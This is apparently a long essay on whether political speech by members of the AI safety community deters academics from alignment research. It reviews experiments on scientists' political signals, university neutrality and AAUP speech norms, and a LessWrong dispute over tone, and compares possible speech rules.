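A survey of academics who have joined the AI safety community can record what they dislike but put up with, but it can't count the people who left, however many members answer it. Suppose that 200 professors look into alignment. Eighty take it up, 90 lose interest because they doubt the danger, and 30 go back to their old research because a prominent member's posts disgust them. A survey of the 80 would find that the posts had kept out none of them, and it would find the same if the posts had driven away 5 professors or 100.

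These samples all favor people who were already engaged with AI safety or its community. Bo and colleagues recruited at a conference on AI safety and ethics, and MATS counts people who applied. The people in the Twitter argument cared enough about LessWrong to spend days arguing about it. Hadfield-Menell's economist is the only person in any of the samples who reportedly gave up on alignment, and we don't have his own account.

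Even if somebody found the researchers who left, the reasons they gave might be unreliable. "The work isn't rigorous" sounds more professional than "I can't stand those people", so a professor who was put off by a post on race might complain about standards. Another might blame politics when the real reason was a failed grant application. Many would have no reason to give, because they saw something off-putting, felt a little less interested, and forgot about it.

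A better survey would sample authors from large machine-learning conferences, whether or not they had shown interest in safety. It would first ask why they don't work on alignment, without suggesting answers, and only then ask about politics. The share who raised politics unprompted would probably be too low, since some would be reluctant to mention it, and the share who agreed when prompted that politics was a reason would probably be too high. The true figure might well lie between them. Experiments in other fields change only the political signal and measure how people respond, so they don't depend on people explaining their own motives correctly.

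### Which obstacles have the best evidence

This ranking reflects the strength of the evidence that each obstacle keeps academics away, not how many it keeps away.

| Rank | Obstacle | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insularity | Named researchers' own accounts, some of which Habryka and Chan partly accepted | Most of these researchers kept working on alignment |
| 2 | Disbelief in the risk | Krueger's account of academic opinion, and published statements by critics in AI ethics | Much of it predates AI risk becoming a mainstream subject |
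| 3 | Publication venues | Krueger's list of reasons, and Bradley's for never taking part | Many younger safety researchers now reportedly publish at conferences |
| 4 | Funding | Bo and colleagues' ratings, and the British grants | The ratings cover one kind of research, and a reader supplied the grant figures |
| 5 | Jargon | Complaints from Hadfield-Menell and a reader of introductions | Both made them in passing |
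| 6 | Politics | One former industry researcher's description of colleagues' attitudes | It is a composite, and names no academic who stayed away |

The order of the top three is debatable. Disbelief has probably kept out far more academics than rudeness on a forum has, since most of them never visited the forum. It ranks below insularity only because observers reported disbelief in others, while Hadfield-Menell and Kulveit described their own experiences. Disbelief should also be shrinking as AI systems improve. Publication venues may matter more to a doctoral student, who needs papers to get a job, than to a professor with tenure.

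Of the reasons academics give, politics comes last by a wide margin. Hadfield-Menell, Cohen and Bradley could have raised any complaint, and they chose the quality of argument, a lack of curiosity and poor standards. That is modest evidence that politics wasn't their main objection. It would be stronger if politics were easier to raise. An academic who says in public that members' views on race put her off can expect a long argument about race, which is harder to face than the argument about peer review she could expect if she called the community insular.

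The categories may also overlap. When Saphra's colleagues felt somebody was recruiting them to a religion, they may have been reacting to the urgency, the unfamiliar vocabulary, the close friendships or something a member had posted. A professor who forms such an impression over several years probably couldn't say how much each contributed.

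## What experiments show about political signals

Experiments on political signals typically ask people to judge similar scientists, only some of whom have revealed their politics. Most participants were members of the American public, and none were deciding whether to work on AI safety. But their reactions can be used to estimate roughly how much one speaker's words harm colleagues and whether approval from allies makes up for disapproval from opponents. People in the debate have mostly guessed at both.

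### Scientists who post on Twitter

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) first measured how often academics post about politics. They collected the tweets of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022 and used language models to find and classify posts about abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution and racial equality. About 44% of the academics had taken a side on at least one of these subjects, compared with 7% of ordinary American users. The share was 65% in the social sciences and 43% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A single opinionated post in those seven years was enough to count, which is a low bar, but a professor who uses Twitter has probably seen her colleagues' politics long before she looks up anyone in AI safety.

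For their main experiment, Alabrese and colleagues recruited 1,704 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person read five invented profiles of scientists, which varied at random in gender, field, seniority and university. Every profile also had a Twitter biography and a real tweet, which made the scientist appear strongly or moderately Democratic, strongly or moderately Republican, or neutral. Respondents rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. The table compares the ratings with those of the neutral scientist.

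| Scientist's apparent politics | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

On average, every political signal lowered the scientist's credibility, and stronger signals lowered it more. Most of the drop came from respondents on the opposing political side. Democrats barely reacted to a Democratic scientist, and Republicans slightly preferred a moderate Republican to a neutral one. Willingness to read an opinion piece by the scientist followed a similar pattern, falling 42% for the strong Republican and 11% for the strong Democrat. The results hardly changed when Alabrese and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,000 new respondents. A newer version of the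 paper, *Politicized scientists* (2025), reports the same pattern among about 4,000 Americans.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of a single post in real life. Respondents saw one biography and one tweet, whereas a researcher's followers see political posts scattered among posts about papers. Reading five profiles in a row also makes the differences between them easy to notice. But somebody who posts about immigration every day sends the signal hundreds of times, and no experiment of this kind measures the effect of that repetition.

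Alabrese and colleagues found no sign that the public is more forgiving of political posts when scientists stay within their expertise, as advocates of restraint want them to. Because the researchers assigned fields at random, some scientists happened to tweet about their own discipline and others didn't, and respondents rated the two groups alike. The comparison is indirect, since the study wasn't designed to vary expertise.

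In a second task, every scientist was an economist discussing economic research. Some respondents read about a study showing that certain policies harm migrants' health, and others read about a piece of economic theory with no political content. Republicans found the economist with the migrant study 12% less credible than the one with the theory. A left-wing phrase in her biography lowered their rating by about another 5%, and a right-wing phrase raised it by about the same amount. Her research therefore lowered her credibility among Republicans more than an open sign of her politics did. AI safety researchers who find that companies need regulation may face a similar penalty, even if they say nothing about other political issues such as housing.

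The closest test of off-topic speech is *Credibility Staining and the Boundaries of Expertise*, from the 2026 Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences. Participants read tweets by a fictional marine biologist, one about the expansion of a fishing zone and one about gun control. When her view on guns conflicted with theirs, they found her less credible, even on marine biology. Strong partisans reacted most. This result matches almost exactly the prediction in the ControlAI essay, which used an invented controversy over worms. But the experiment tested only gun control, an issue on which Americans are bitterly divided, so it gives little reason to think that a post about zoning would do the same harm.

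### A journal's endorsement

Reputational spillover occurs only if a political statement changes how people see the speaker's colleagues as well as the speaker. Zhang (2023) measured both effects in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. The scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design. He then asked all of them how much they trusted Nature and American scientists in general. His analysis covers the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump.

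News of the endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust in Nature's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the bottom fifth. Their trust in the journal's impartiality fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Zhang also offered participants a choice of sources for articles about how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants. About 37% of Trump supporters who hadn't heard of the endorsement asked for Nature's article. Hearing of it cut that share by 14 percentage points, so their distrust affected where they looked for information about their own health.

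Nature's endorsement of Biden raised his supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge by only 0.11 standard deviations and didn't clearly change their trust in its impartiality. It also didn't measurably change participants' opinions of the two candidates.

Trump supporters' trust in American scientists also fell, by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality. These drops were about a sixth to a quarter as large as the drops in trust in Nature itself. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed Zhang's data and confirmed the large loss of trust in the journal, but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists fell.

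Newer experiments make it more likely that some spillover occurs. Syropoulos and colleagues, in *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journal Decrease Trust in Science* (2026), ran three experiments with 6,281 people in total. According to Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, participants read a neutral description of a journal, either alone or with extracts from its real endorsement in the 2020 or 2024 election. The extracts lowered trust in science as a whole among conservatives and moderates, while liberals hardly reacted.

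Pielke uses these results to argue against endorsements by institutions, but defends individual scientists' right to speak about politics. Zhang doubts that the spillover would be as large for a less famous journal, because people may see Nature as representative of science in general. People might likewise see a well-known founder as representative of AI safety, which fits the restraint view's stricter standard for people in public roles.

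The reaction in Zhang's study also depended on how likely participants had thought it was that Nature had made an endorsement, which he asked before telling them anything. Trump supporters who considered it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. If academics react the same way, a respected alignment researcher's first surprising post does much more damage than a tenth post by someone already notorious. Professors who have assumed for years that the field is full of eccentrics may lose little trust because they had little to begin with.

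### Advocacy on a scientist's own subject

In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether scientists lose credibility when they call for action. Jacobs's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes the experiment. 1,235 Americans read about a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, who was either a climate scientist or a television meteorologist, and then read one of six Facebook posts by him. The mildest reported a new measurement of carbon dioxide. Others described the risks of climate change, weighed two policies or called for action in general terms. Of the two strongest, one asked for limits on power plant emissions and the other for more nuclear power stations.

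Only the post about nuclear power made Wilson less credible, and only slightly, according to Eos. Trust in climate scientists didn't fall noticeably. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time, so the public may have objected to the policy rather than to a scientist recommending one. Kotcher and colleagues also suggested that people suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power.

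One of Kotcher's co-authors pointed out in The Conversation that they hadn't tested any openly partisan statement, and that participants rated all six posts as more scientific than political. The posts only advertised an interview, which participants never saw. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other people did, whatever he wrote.

*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments on how people judge scientists who protest. In one, 491 Americans were shown two environmental scientists, one who went to rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave public lectures. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 and the lecturer's at 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. The two scientists' messages were about equally persuasive. In a second experiment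 with 636 people, the activist had been arrested for blocking a railway, and the other scientist only taught and did research. The gap in perceived expertise grew to 0.63 standard deviations, and participants trusted the activist's field less, by 0.25 standard deviations.

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, seem to contradict this. They described protests against oil and gas drilling to 2,856 Americans and found that a scientist who joined in, even in civil disobedience, lost no credibility. But as Thürmer and colleagues observe, the comparison was with a scientist who had publicly endorsed the protest, not with one who had stayed out of it. If endorsing the protest had already lowered her credibility, joining it may not have lowered it further.

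### Why the results differ

The next table gives effects in standard deviations, so it leaves out the experiment on tweets, whose results are percentages. Small differences between rows mean little because the studies asked different questions.

| Signal | Who judged | Loss to the speaker | Loss to the wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for action on climate change (Kotcher and colleagues) | American public | None found | None found |
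| Rallies and letters to politicians (Thürmer and colleagues) | American public | 0.15 | Not measured |
| Arrest at a blockade (Thürmer and colleagues) | American public | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Endorsement of Biden (Zhang) | Trump supporters | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.13 to 0.16, disputed |
| Endorsement of Biden (Zhang) | Biden supporters | None, or a small gain | None found |

The difference is partly due to what readers learned. Dr Wilson's posts gave his views on his own subject, while Nature revealed which party it supported, so members of the other party could draw conclusions about everything else it published. Zhang explains the contrast with a scale of advocacy proposed by the climate scientist Simon Donner, which places telling people how to vote near the top and supporting a policy lower down. The arrested activist broke the law, which may lower people's opinion of someone even when party politics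 isn't involved.

Who judges the speaker matters at least as much. A loss of trust among Trump supporters and no change among Biden supporters average out to a moderate loss that neither group showed. Kotcher and colleagues surveyed the general public about policies that many people supported. If they had surveyed only opponents of climate policy, they might have found a larger loss, although conservatives in their experiment already distrusted Wilson when he stuck to the facts.

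This means that speaking about AI policy should do the speaker relatively little harm as long as AI isn't a party issue. Endorsing a candidate is riskier for a researcher. None of these experiments tested taboo claims about race and intelligence, which members of the community have argued about more bitterly than any endorsement. Many people on both political sides find such claims offensive, so a scientist who made one might have fewer allies to offset the harm than a partisan does.

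### Judges who resemble academics

Professors are more educated than the average respondent and more likely to be on the left. The closest substitute for them in these studies is a group of 135 journalists from several countries, whom Alabrese and colleagues also asked to rate scientists. About 62% of the journalists were liberal. On average, they rated a strongly Republican scientist 33% less credible than a neutral one and were 40% less willing to feature the Republican's opinion piece in a newsletter. For a strongly Democratic scientist, the reductions were only 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from chance. The conservative journalists judged the Democrat harshly, but there were too few of them to affect the average much.

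If academics react as these journalists did, a researcher who posts in favour of immigration will put off almost none of them, while one who posts against it will put off many. That supports the earlier suspicion that even-handed restraint makes more sense when dealing with Congress than with universities. The evidence is indirect, though, because the journalists saw only short biographies and were choosing people to quote. A source's reputation matters more for that purpose than it does to a professor who can read the researcher's paper herself.

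Evidence about how academics treat one another is mixed. Ethan Fosse, Neil Gross and Joseph Ma ran an audit, an experiment in which researchers pose as members of the public to see how an institution treats them. They emailed doctoral programmes as prospective students and sometimes mentioned their politics. The replies showed no meaningful bias, according to UBC News' *Professors and politics* (2017). The Harvard Crimson described a similar audit by Fosse, Gross and Jeremy Freese, who posed as students and wrote to professors. Some of the supposed students said they had worked on a Democratic or Republican presidential campaign, and the professors' replies didn't differ by party.

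The National Association of Scholars' *A Flawed Experiment* called the admissions audit an ingenious idea that "foundered on the details". Answering an email takes a few minutes, so a department that rejects conservatives could still answer them politely, and the audits couldn't detect that.

Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers got a less reassuring result in 2012, when they surveyed about 800 social and personality psychologists in two rounds. In the round that asked about discrimination, more than a third of respondents said they would be at least somewhat inclined to favour a liberal over an equally qualified conservative when hiring. Respondents were less likely to say they would discriminate when reviewing papers. The survey covered one left-leaning discipline, and people don't always do what they say they would. Its hiring result is compatible with the email result, because a director of graduate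 study can answer emails without having to reject anyone, unlike a hiring committee.

Both kinds of study concern academics who judge a particular person's politics. A professor who avoids alignment because of a stranger's posts would be making a larger inference, from those posts to a whole field. The audits suggest how that could happen without discrimination. According to the Crimson, Gross and Fosse concluded that professors are mostly liberal because liberals choose academic careers, which they see as compatible with their politics. If they are right, a profession's political reputation can change who applies even when the profession treats all applicants alike. But academia acquired its reputation over generations, and a few well-known accounts on X may not be enough to give AI safety a political reputation.

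### What scientists expect and leave unsaid

Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists from around the world, more than 60% of whom worked at universities. They told the scientists that the public gave politically silent colleagues a trust score of 7.2 out of 10, and offered a small bonus for correctly guessing the score of colleagues who expressed political opinions. On average, the scientists expected expressing political opinions to reduce trust by 30%, but the measured reduction was 16.6%.

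Scientists who overestimate the penalty may keep quieter than they need to. But the 16.6% average covers very different cases. A guess of 30% was far too high for the two moderate profiles, which lost 7% and 9%, and too low for the strong Republican, who lost 39%. A conservative researcher who says nothing may therefore have judged the risk quite well. If such researchers keep quiet and their progressive colleagues don't, the field will look more politically uniform to outsiders than it is.

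The same scientists thought it acceptable to post political opinions about their own field but inappropriate to post them about other subjects. They believed that most of their peers agreed, and said they were more hesitant to post outside their expertise. This is the most direct evidence that academics share the restraint view's norm. But 44% of academics on Twitter had taken a political side, so either many of them break the norm or they count much of politics as part of their field. Disapproving of a colleague's posts is also a much milder reaction than refusing to work on the same problem.

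*Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes two fears behind this kind of caution: that advocacy will reduce public trust in science, and that other scientists will doubt the advocates' ability to do objective work. The experiments on tweets, protests and endorsements measured only public trust. The worry about recruiting academics depends on something closer to the doubts of other scientists.

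### From a lower opinion to a different decision

A person can think less of somebody and still work with them. Vanessa Burbano's 2021 field experiment came closer to measuring that decision. She hired workers through an online labour platform and told some of them where their employer stood on a divisive political issue. Those who disagreed were less motivated than workers who weren't told, but those who agreed weren't measurably more motivated.

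Her workers had taken a short job for money and could leave without consequences. Professors who move into alignment commit years of work and their students' careers, so they have stronger reasons to ignore an irritating stranger. They also have more time to find out about the people they would be joining. An 11% fall in credibility doesn't mean 11% fewer professors will enter alignment. Most who see a post will have already decided or have no interest in the field, and it can change the minds of only those who are close to undecided.

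Still, among both Burbano's workers and Zhang's participants, opponents reacted much more strongly than allies. That is the most useful finding from this research for AI safety, because it affects whether political speech attracts more recruits than it drives away.

### An illustrative calculation

Every number about academics in this example is invented. Suppose that 1,000 academics might take up alignment, and that half of them see or hear about a member's political speech. Of those 500, 2% are deterred, meaning that they would have joined and now won't. Another 1% are attracted, meaning that they wouldn't have joined and now will. The field loses 10 people and gains 5, for a net loss of 5:

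net change = academics × share who see the speech × (share attracted − share deterred)

The net effect is negative whenever the speech deters more people than it attracts. The share of people who see it changes only the size of the effect. If 50 people saw the speech instead of 500, the expected loss would be half a person.

Recruits also differ in how much they contribute. If each person attracted does twice as much valuable research as each person deterred, attracting 5 people offsets deterring 10. In general, the gain and loss are equal when the value of an attracted recruit, relative to a deterred one, equals the number deterred divided by the number attracted. Richard Ngo's argument that tolerance keeps original thinkers implies that this relative value is high, while Lukas Gloor's worry about losing considerate people implies that it is lower.

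The experiments suggest that the two shares depend on the audience's politics. Suppose that 400 of the 500 lean left and 100 lean right, and that a post attracts 1% of those who agree with it. To estimate the share of opponents it deters, the table uses two ratios from the experiment by Alabrese and colleagues. Republicans marked down a moderate Democrat about five times as much as they marked up a moderate Republican, which would mean that the post deters 5% of opponents. When they rated their willingness to read an opinion piece, the ratio was only about 1.5 to 1, which would mean 1.5%.

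| Post | Opponents deterred | People attracted | People deterred | Net change | Relative value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 5% | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1.25 |
| Right-wing | 5% | 1 | 20 | −19 | 20 |
| Left-wing | 1.5% | 4 | 1.5 | +2.5 | 0.375 |
| Right-wing | 1.5% | 1 | 6 | −5 | 6 |

With the higher ratio, a post loses more people than it attracts unless at least five in six of those who see it agree with it. With the lower ratio, three in five is enough. A left-wing post to this audience could therefore help or hurt slightly, while a right-wing post hurts at either ratio unless the few people it attracts are exceptionally good. The audience's politics alone produce this difference, since the example assumes that left-wing and right-wing academics react identically to opinions they dislike.

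The losses are smaller if political signals influence academics less than the example assumes. If attraction and deterrence are a tenth as strong, the worst-case loss in the table falls from 19 to about 2 people per 1,000.

The formula also compares speech with silence, but leaves out any academics who would be put off by a rule requiring silence. If such a rule deterred 0.5% of all 1,000 academics, the field would lose 5 people. That is more than it loses from the left-wing post in any row of the table, the same as it loses from the right-wing post at the lower ratio, and about a quarter of what it loses from the right-wing post at the higher ratio.

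## Whether a fair rule can be drawn

A rule about political speech can itself put academics off, especially if they suspect it applies only to some people. A fair rule would treat two posts alike if they differed only in which side they took. It would be clear enough that people with opposing politics would usually agree on whether someone had broken it, and it would bind the people who enforce it. Universities have argued about such rules for more than a century, so they offer models that professors already know.

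### Silent institutions and free members

Under institutional neutrality, an organisation stays out of politics and its members say what they like. A committee at the University of Chicago set out the best-known version during the Vietnam War, in the *Kalven Report* (Kalven, Franklin, Kolb and colleagues, 1967). The committee called the university "the home and sponsor of critics" but denied that the university was itself a critic. It reasoned that a university cannot take a collective position without overriding the members who disagree, and so should keep quiet to give professors and students "the fullest freedom" to take part in politics.

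Kalven and his colleagues allowed two exceptions. A university should oppose measures that threaten its mission or free inquiry, and in rare cases it might have to consider social values when it manages property, accepts money or awards honours. The economist George Stigler, who sat on the committee, rejected the second exception because he thought using such decisions to promote moral or political values would damage the university's integrity.

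For over fifty years, few universities copied Chicago's neutrality policy. *The Rising Tide of Statement Neutrality in Higher Education* (Arnold, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) counted eight North American institutions with such policies before the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, and at least 148 by the end of 2024. Arnold, Shaw and their colleagues work for Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for neutrality. Its list later reached 157, according to The College Fix, a small share of the more than 2,600 four-year colleges in the United States. Southern Methodist University adopted a policy in April 2026, according to ACTA's *Adopt a Policy of Institutional Neutrality*. In Britain, a campaign group found that 18% of 178 universities had formally committed to neutrality, according to Times Higher Education's *Fifth of UK universities publicly embrace ‘political neutrality’* (2026).

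Laws in states such as Indiana, North Carolina and Utah required some of these universities to be neutral. PEN America, which defends free expression, counts such mandates as indirect censorship.

A safety organisation could copy the Chicago model by speaking about AI policy, staying silent on other politics and leaving its staff free to post. The model doesn't fit perfectly, because the Chicago committee insisted that a university is not a lobby, while some safety organisations do lobby. A bigger problem is that neutrality depends on outsiders knowing who speaks for the institution. The AI safety community has no leader who could decline to comment on its behalf, so a professor who looks it up may treat its most visible social media accounts as its official voice.

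*On Institutional Neutrality* (2025), by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), concludes that neutrality is neither necessary for academic freedom nor incompatible with it, and disputes the Chicago committee's claim that a collective position always inhibits dissent. The AAUP worries more about a university publicly condemning one member's speech, because this may frighten everybody else. By that reasoning, Oxford's condemnation of Nick Bostrom's email was more likely to discourage speech than an official statement on climate policy would have been. The AAUP also expects more pressure to conform when a department takes a position than when a whole university does, and suggests anonymous votes. This concern is relevant to safety organisations because most are closer in size to a department.

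### Professors who speak as citizens

The *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, agreed by the AAUP and an association of colleges, sets the usual standard for professors' speech as citizens. Their university should not censor or discipline them for it. In return, they should be accurate, show "appropriate restraint", respect other people's opinions and make clear that they aren't speaking for the university. The reason given is that the public "may judge their profession and their institution by their utterances", which is the kind of reputational spillover later debated on LessWrong.

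They also made the duty of restraint very hard to enforce. Under the original agreement, a university could bring charges if a professor's public remarks raised grave doubts about their fitness for the job. In its *Committee A Statement on Extramural Utterances* (1964), the AAUP explained that an opinion cannot justify dismissal unless it clearly demonstrates unfitness, which opinions rarely do. A committee of other professors, preferably elected, should hear the case and consider the person's whole record as a teacher and scholar.

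An academic used to these standards would understand why some people in AI safety want restraint and, like the scientists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed, might agree with them. She might still find a norm restricting what people post on personal accounts strange, because her university limits its own statements so that she can speak, whereas safety organisations campaign publicly and would be asking individuals to hold back.

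The penalties would be unfamiliar too. If Oliver Habryka is right about the field's largest funder, people can lose grants for being controversial without hearing a charge or getting a chance to answer it. A tenured professor with her own funding could ignore such a norm, but a researcher who depends on annual grants or a doctoral student who hopes to work at a safety organisation could not.

This comparison may overstate how much freedom universities give professors. *Non-Disciplinary Professorial Speech*, a law article, argues that the First Amendment gives American professors only weak protection when they speak outside their discipline, and that the profession's own norms are decaying. Professors may expect more freedom than their universities would give them.

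### Public roles, pseudonyms and guest lists

The 2026 essays in favour of restraint apply it most strongly to people in public roles. University policies also focus on leaders. Of the policies that Arnold and colleagues studied, 72% explicitly cover senior leaders, 51% cover professors speaking in an official capacity, and 29% cover departments and similar units. But these policies apply only when somebody speaks for the university, so a president who gives an opinion as a private citizen might not be breaking them. A norm on personal accounts would therefore cover speech that these policies do not.

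The rule would also have to define a public role. Job titles are easy to check, but they would miss somebody like Geoffrey Miller, who says he has 150,000 followers on X. Follower counts reflect influence better, but a student whose joke went viral would take on new duties overnight without having agreed to represent anyone.

Separate venues avoid this problem. LessWrong keeps most politics off its front page, and a researcher could keep one account for AI and another, under a pseudonym, for everything else. This treats left and right alike because nobody has to judge the opinion. The separation fails if somebody connects the two accounts, as HuffPost did with Richard Hanania's old pseudonym. Using a pseudonym is also a greater drawback for people who want to change minds, since readers have less reason to trust a stranger.

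For event organisers, the closest academic precedent is Yale's Woodward Report of 1974, which the AAUP discusses. The report said that anyone invited to speak on campus should be able to do so, and that Yale should punish people who stopped them. Kenneth Barnes, a law student on the committee, dissented. He thought that an apparently neutral rule ignored the imbalance of power between minorities and the majority, and that free expression shouldn't always outrank values such as equal opportunity. Critics of the Manifest conference made a similar argument fifty years later.

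The Woodward Report protects guests who already have an invitation, so it doesn't oblige organisers to invite anyone. They can ban advocates of racial hierarchy without breaking the report's rules. Such a ban is easier to apply evenly if organisers publish it before they draw up the guest list. If they wait until somebody objects to a name, they will be judging the person and the rule at the same time.

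### The argument over Geoffrey Miller

Some members would rather regulate tone than content, but a LessWrong dispute in September 2025 showed how hard it is to do this in a politically neutral way. Miller, who had defended blunt speakers after the Bostrom affair, is a conservative who wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI. He made that case at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, where he urged the audience to treat people who build such systems as traitors to their nation and faith. *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (Remmelt, 2025) excerpted a news report about the conference, and readers argued about whether AI safety should ally with such people.

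One reader said that Miller was already a member of the community "in good standing". Habryka disagreed because, although he liked some of Miller's work, he thought Miller had broken too many norms of reasonable discourse, especially on Twitter (now X). Miller answered that X is for influence and persuasion, and that he writes differently on LessWrong and in academic papers. Habryka accepted that standards differ between sites, but considered Miller too aggressive even for X.

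Miller and Habryka disagreed about what "aggressive" meant. Just after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Miller said it was no day to confuse strong words with violence. He added that biologists use "aggression" for physical attacks. Habryka replied that both biologists and ordinary speakers also use it for intimidation.

As evidence, Habryka quoted three of Miller's posts, including one that called somebody "a sociopathic ghoul", and said there were hundreds more with insults, sneering and calls for violence. The charge about violence was the weakest, since another user searched and mostly found Miller speaking against violence. Habryka found no clear example in a short search and apologised in case he was wrong.

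A different user accused Habryka of behaving much as Miller did. In an earlier argument about a blog post, Habryka had called both the post and the people who shared it uncritically "completely insane". The user estimated that Habryka had broken seven or eight of the commenting guidelines of Hacker News, a technology forum, in that discussion. The user also searched both men's Twitter accounts for a common swear word. Miller had used it once in his own words across some 80,000 posts, while Habryka had used it more often in about a sixteenth as many posts.

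Habryka invited the critic to have a neutral third party compare Habryka's and Miller's accounts. He thought swearing about people was much milder than telling someone that their soul was a dark and bitter pit, as Miller had. The critic conceded that Habryka might insult people less often than Miller, but saw this as only a difference of degree.

A rule could use either measure, and the choice would largely determine who broke it. A ban on swearing would catch Habryka more often, while a ban on elaborate personal insults would probably catch Miller. Habryka runs LessWrong, so he was also closer than Miller to being the one who judges violations.

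The posts Habryka quoted were political insults, two of them apparently directed at the left-wing commentator Cenk Uygur and the Labour politician Keir Starmer. People who post mostly about party politics have more chances to insult opponents than people who post about AI, so they will break a rule about tone more often, whichever side they are on. In a community with few conservatives, a conservative's insults are also more likely to target someone other members like.

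Members may also excuse rudeness when they share the anger behind it. One user defended Habryka for swearing about two researchers who had left Epoch, a research group, to found an AI company. The user thought the swearing expressed a justified worry about a threat to society. The critic feared that insiders, unlike outsiders, always get this benefit of the doubt. The defender took that concern seriously, and said from experience that anyone who questions the community's core beliefs has to be "painstakingly careful to be polite".

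Miller had already complained that people on the left exclude conservatives from AI safety. Nothing in the thread shows that Habryka would have excused the same words from a progressive. But he hadn't written down the standard he was applying, so a conservative reader couldn't check whether he would hold a progressive to it too.

Miller also lost some goodwill over his conference speech, in which he had listed rationalists among the groups that share a "millenarian cult" of superintelligent AI. A user who had supported him in the earlier thread asked why he would attack possible allies in front of an audience he wanted to recruit to the same cause. Miller said he had meant that the groups overlap, not that all rationalists agree.

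Written standards of tone exist. *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, a LessWrong post, offers guidelines that people should try to follow, and asks them to treat a polite request for a clearer restatement as friendly. *Rationalist Discourse Is Like Physicist Motors* objects to using the name "rationalist" to promote one set of norms without explaining how they follow from principles of good reasoning. A written standard would have given Habryka and Miller something definite to argue about, but members would first have to accept it.

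### A code for research papers

Within the field, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for researchers who make claims about safety. They include publishing data and failed results, matching the strength of a claim to the evidence, and having outsiders try to disprove major findings. The principles apply only to the research record, meaning the papers, data and disclosures behind a claim, and don't cover political speech.

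The code comes closest to such a rule where it requires researchers to disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Somebody who evaluates an AI bill after giving money to its sponsor might have to mention the donation, although Navaie doesn't discuss that case. He also cites a critic who fears that deference to high-status members and pressure to write in the same style could suppress original ideas. He would address this by making research easier for outsiders to check, and he proposes no rule about what members may say.

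Reviewers who score a paper under the code are in effect taking a side in the dispute between Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Habryka over how to judge a paper. They may use only the paper, its appendices and the material it links to, and may not infer good practice from the author's reputation. Neither a professor's offensive posts nor her good reputation could affect her paper's score.

Navaie also tested whether people could apply his rules consistently, which nobody seems to have tried with the speech norms. Two people independently scored three papers on eight principles and gave the same score in 83% of the 24 cases. The sample was tiny, and Navaie was one of the scorers. But advocates of a speech norm could run a similar test by giving the same anonymous posts to a progressive and a conservative, asking which ones break the rule, and counting how often the two agree.

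He also wants journals and funders to check papers at random, whether or not anybody has complained. This idea would make enforcement fairer because members usually argue about a post only after it has upset somebody, so any political bias in who gets upset also affects who gets into trouble.

### Four rules and five posts

Suppose the leader of a small team at a safety non-profit writes five posts on X under her own name. The first calls for tighter limits on selling AI chips to China, the second calls for less immigration, the third claims that genes explain part of the gap in average test scores between racial groups, the fourth announces that she has given $500 to a candidate for Congress, and the fifth accuses an AI company of breaking its safety promises. The last column of the table assumes that event organisers refuse to host racists.

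| Post | Institutional neutrality | AAUP standard | Restraint that rises with role | Content ban at events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI export controls | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No effect |
| Immigration | Allowed | Allowed | Discouraged | No effect |
| Race and intelligence | Allowed | Allowed, but might raise a question of fitness | Discouraged | Might cost her an invitation |
| Donation to a candidate | Allowed | Allowed | Discouraged, unless her reason is AI policy | No effect |
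| Criticism of an AI company | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | No effect |

The two academic rules restrict individuals so little that they are easy to apply evenly, but they would also leave online nearly everything that might put a professor off. Under the AAUP standard, the person posting should still be accurate and restrained in all five posts, and should say that she isn't speaking for her employer.

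All four rules permit the posts about export controls and the AI company. Under institutional neutrality, her employer could also publish both, because they concern its mission.

Only the role-based rule discourages the post about immigration, and it would leave a doctoral student free to write the same thing. As written, the rule treats a call for more immigration the same way, but if members enforce it by complaining, a mostly left-leaning community will probably complain more about the original post. The rule's boundary is also unclear, because a post supporting visas for AI researchers is about both immigration and AI policy.

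The rules differ most on the post about race and intelligence. Institutional neutrality protects the researcher as long as her employer doesn't endorse the claim. Under the AAUP standard, the outcome would depend on whether the post shows that she can't do her job. That would be hard to argue if she only studies the inside of AI models, and easier if she also chooses which students to admit to a training programme. The rule based on roles discourages the post for the same reason it discourages the one about immigration. Anyone who considers the post racist will find that response far too mild. The content ban would apply to a student as much as to her, but organisers would have to decide whether a claim about test scores is racist when its author says nothing about anyone's rights or worth. Two judges with different politics are least likely to agree on that question.

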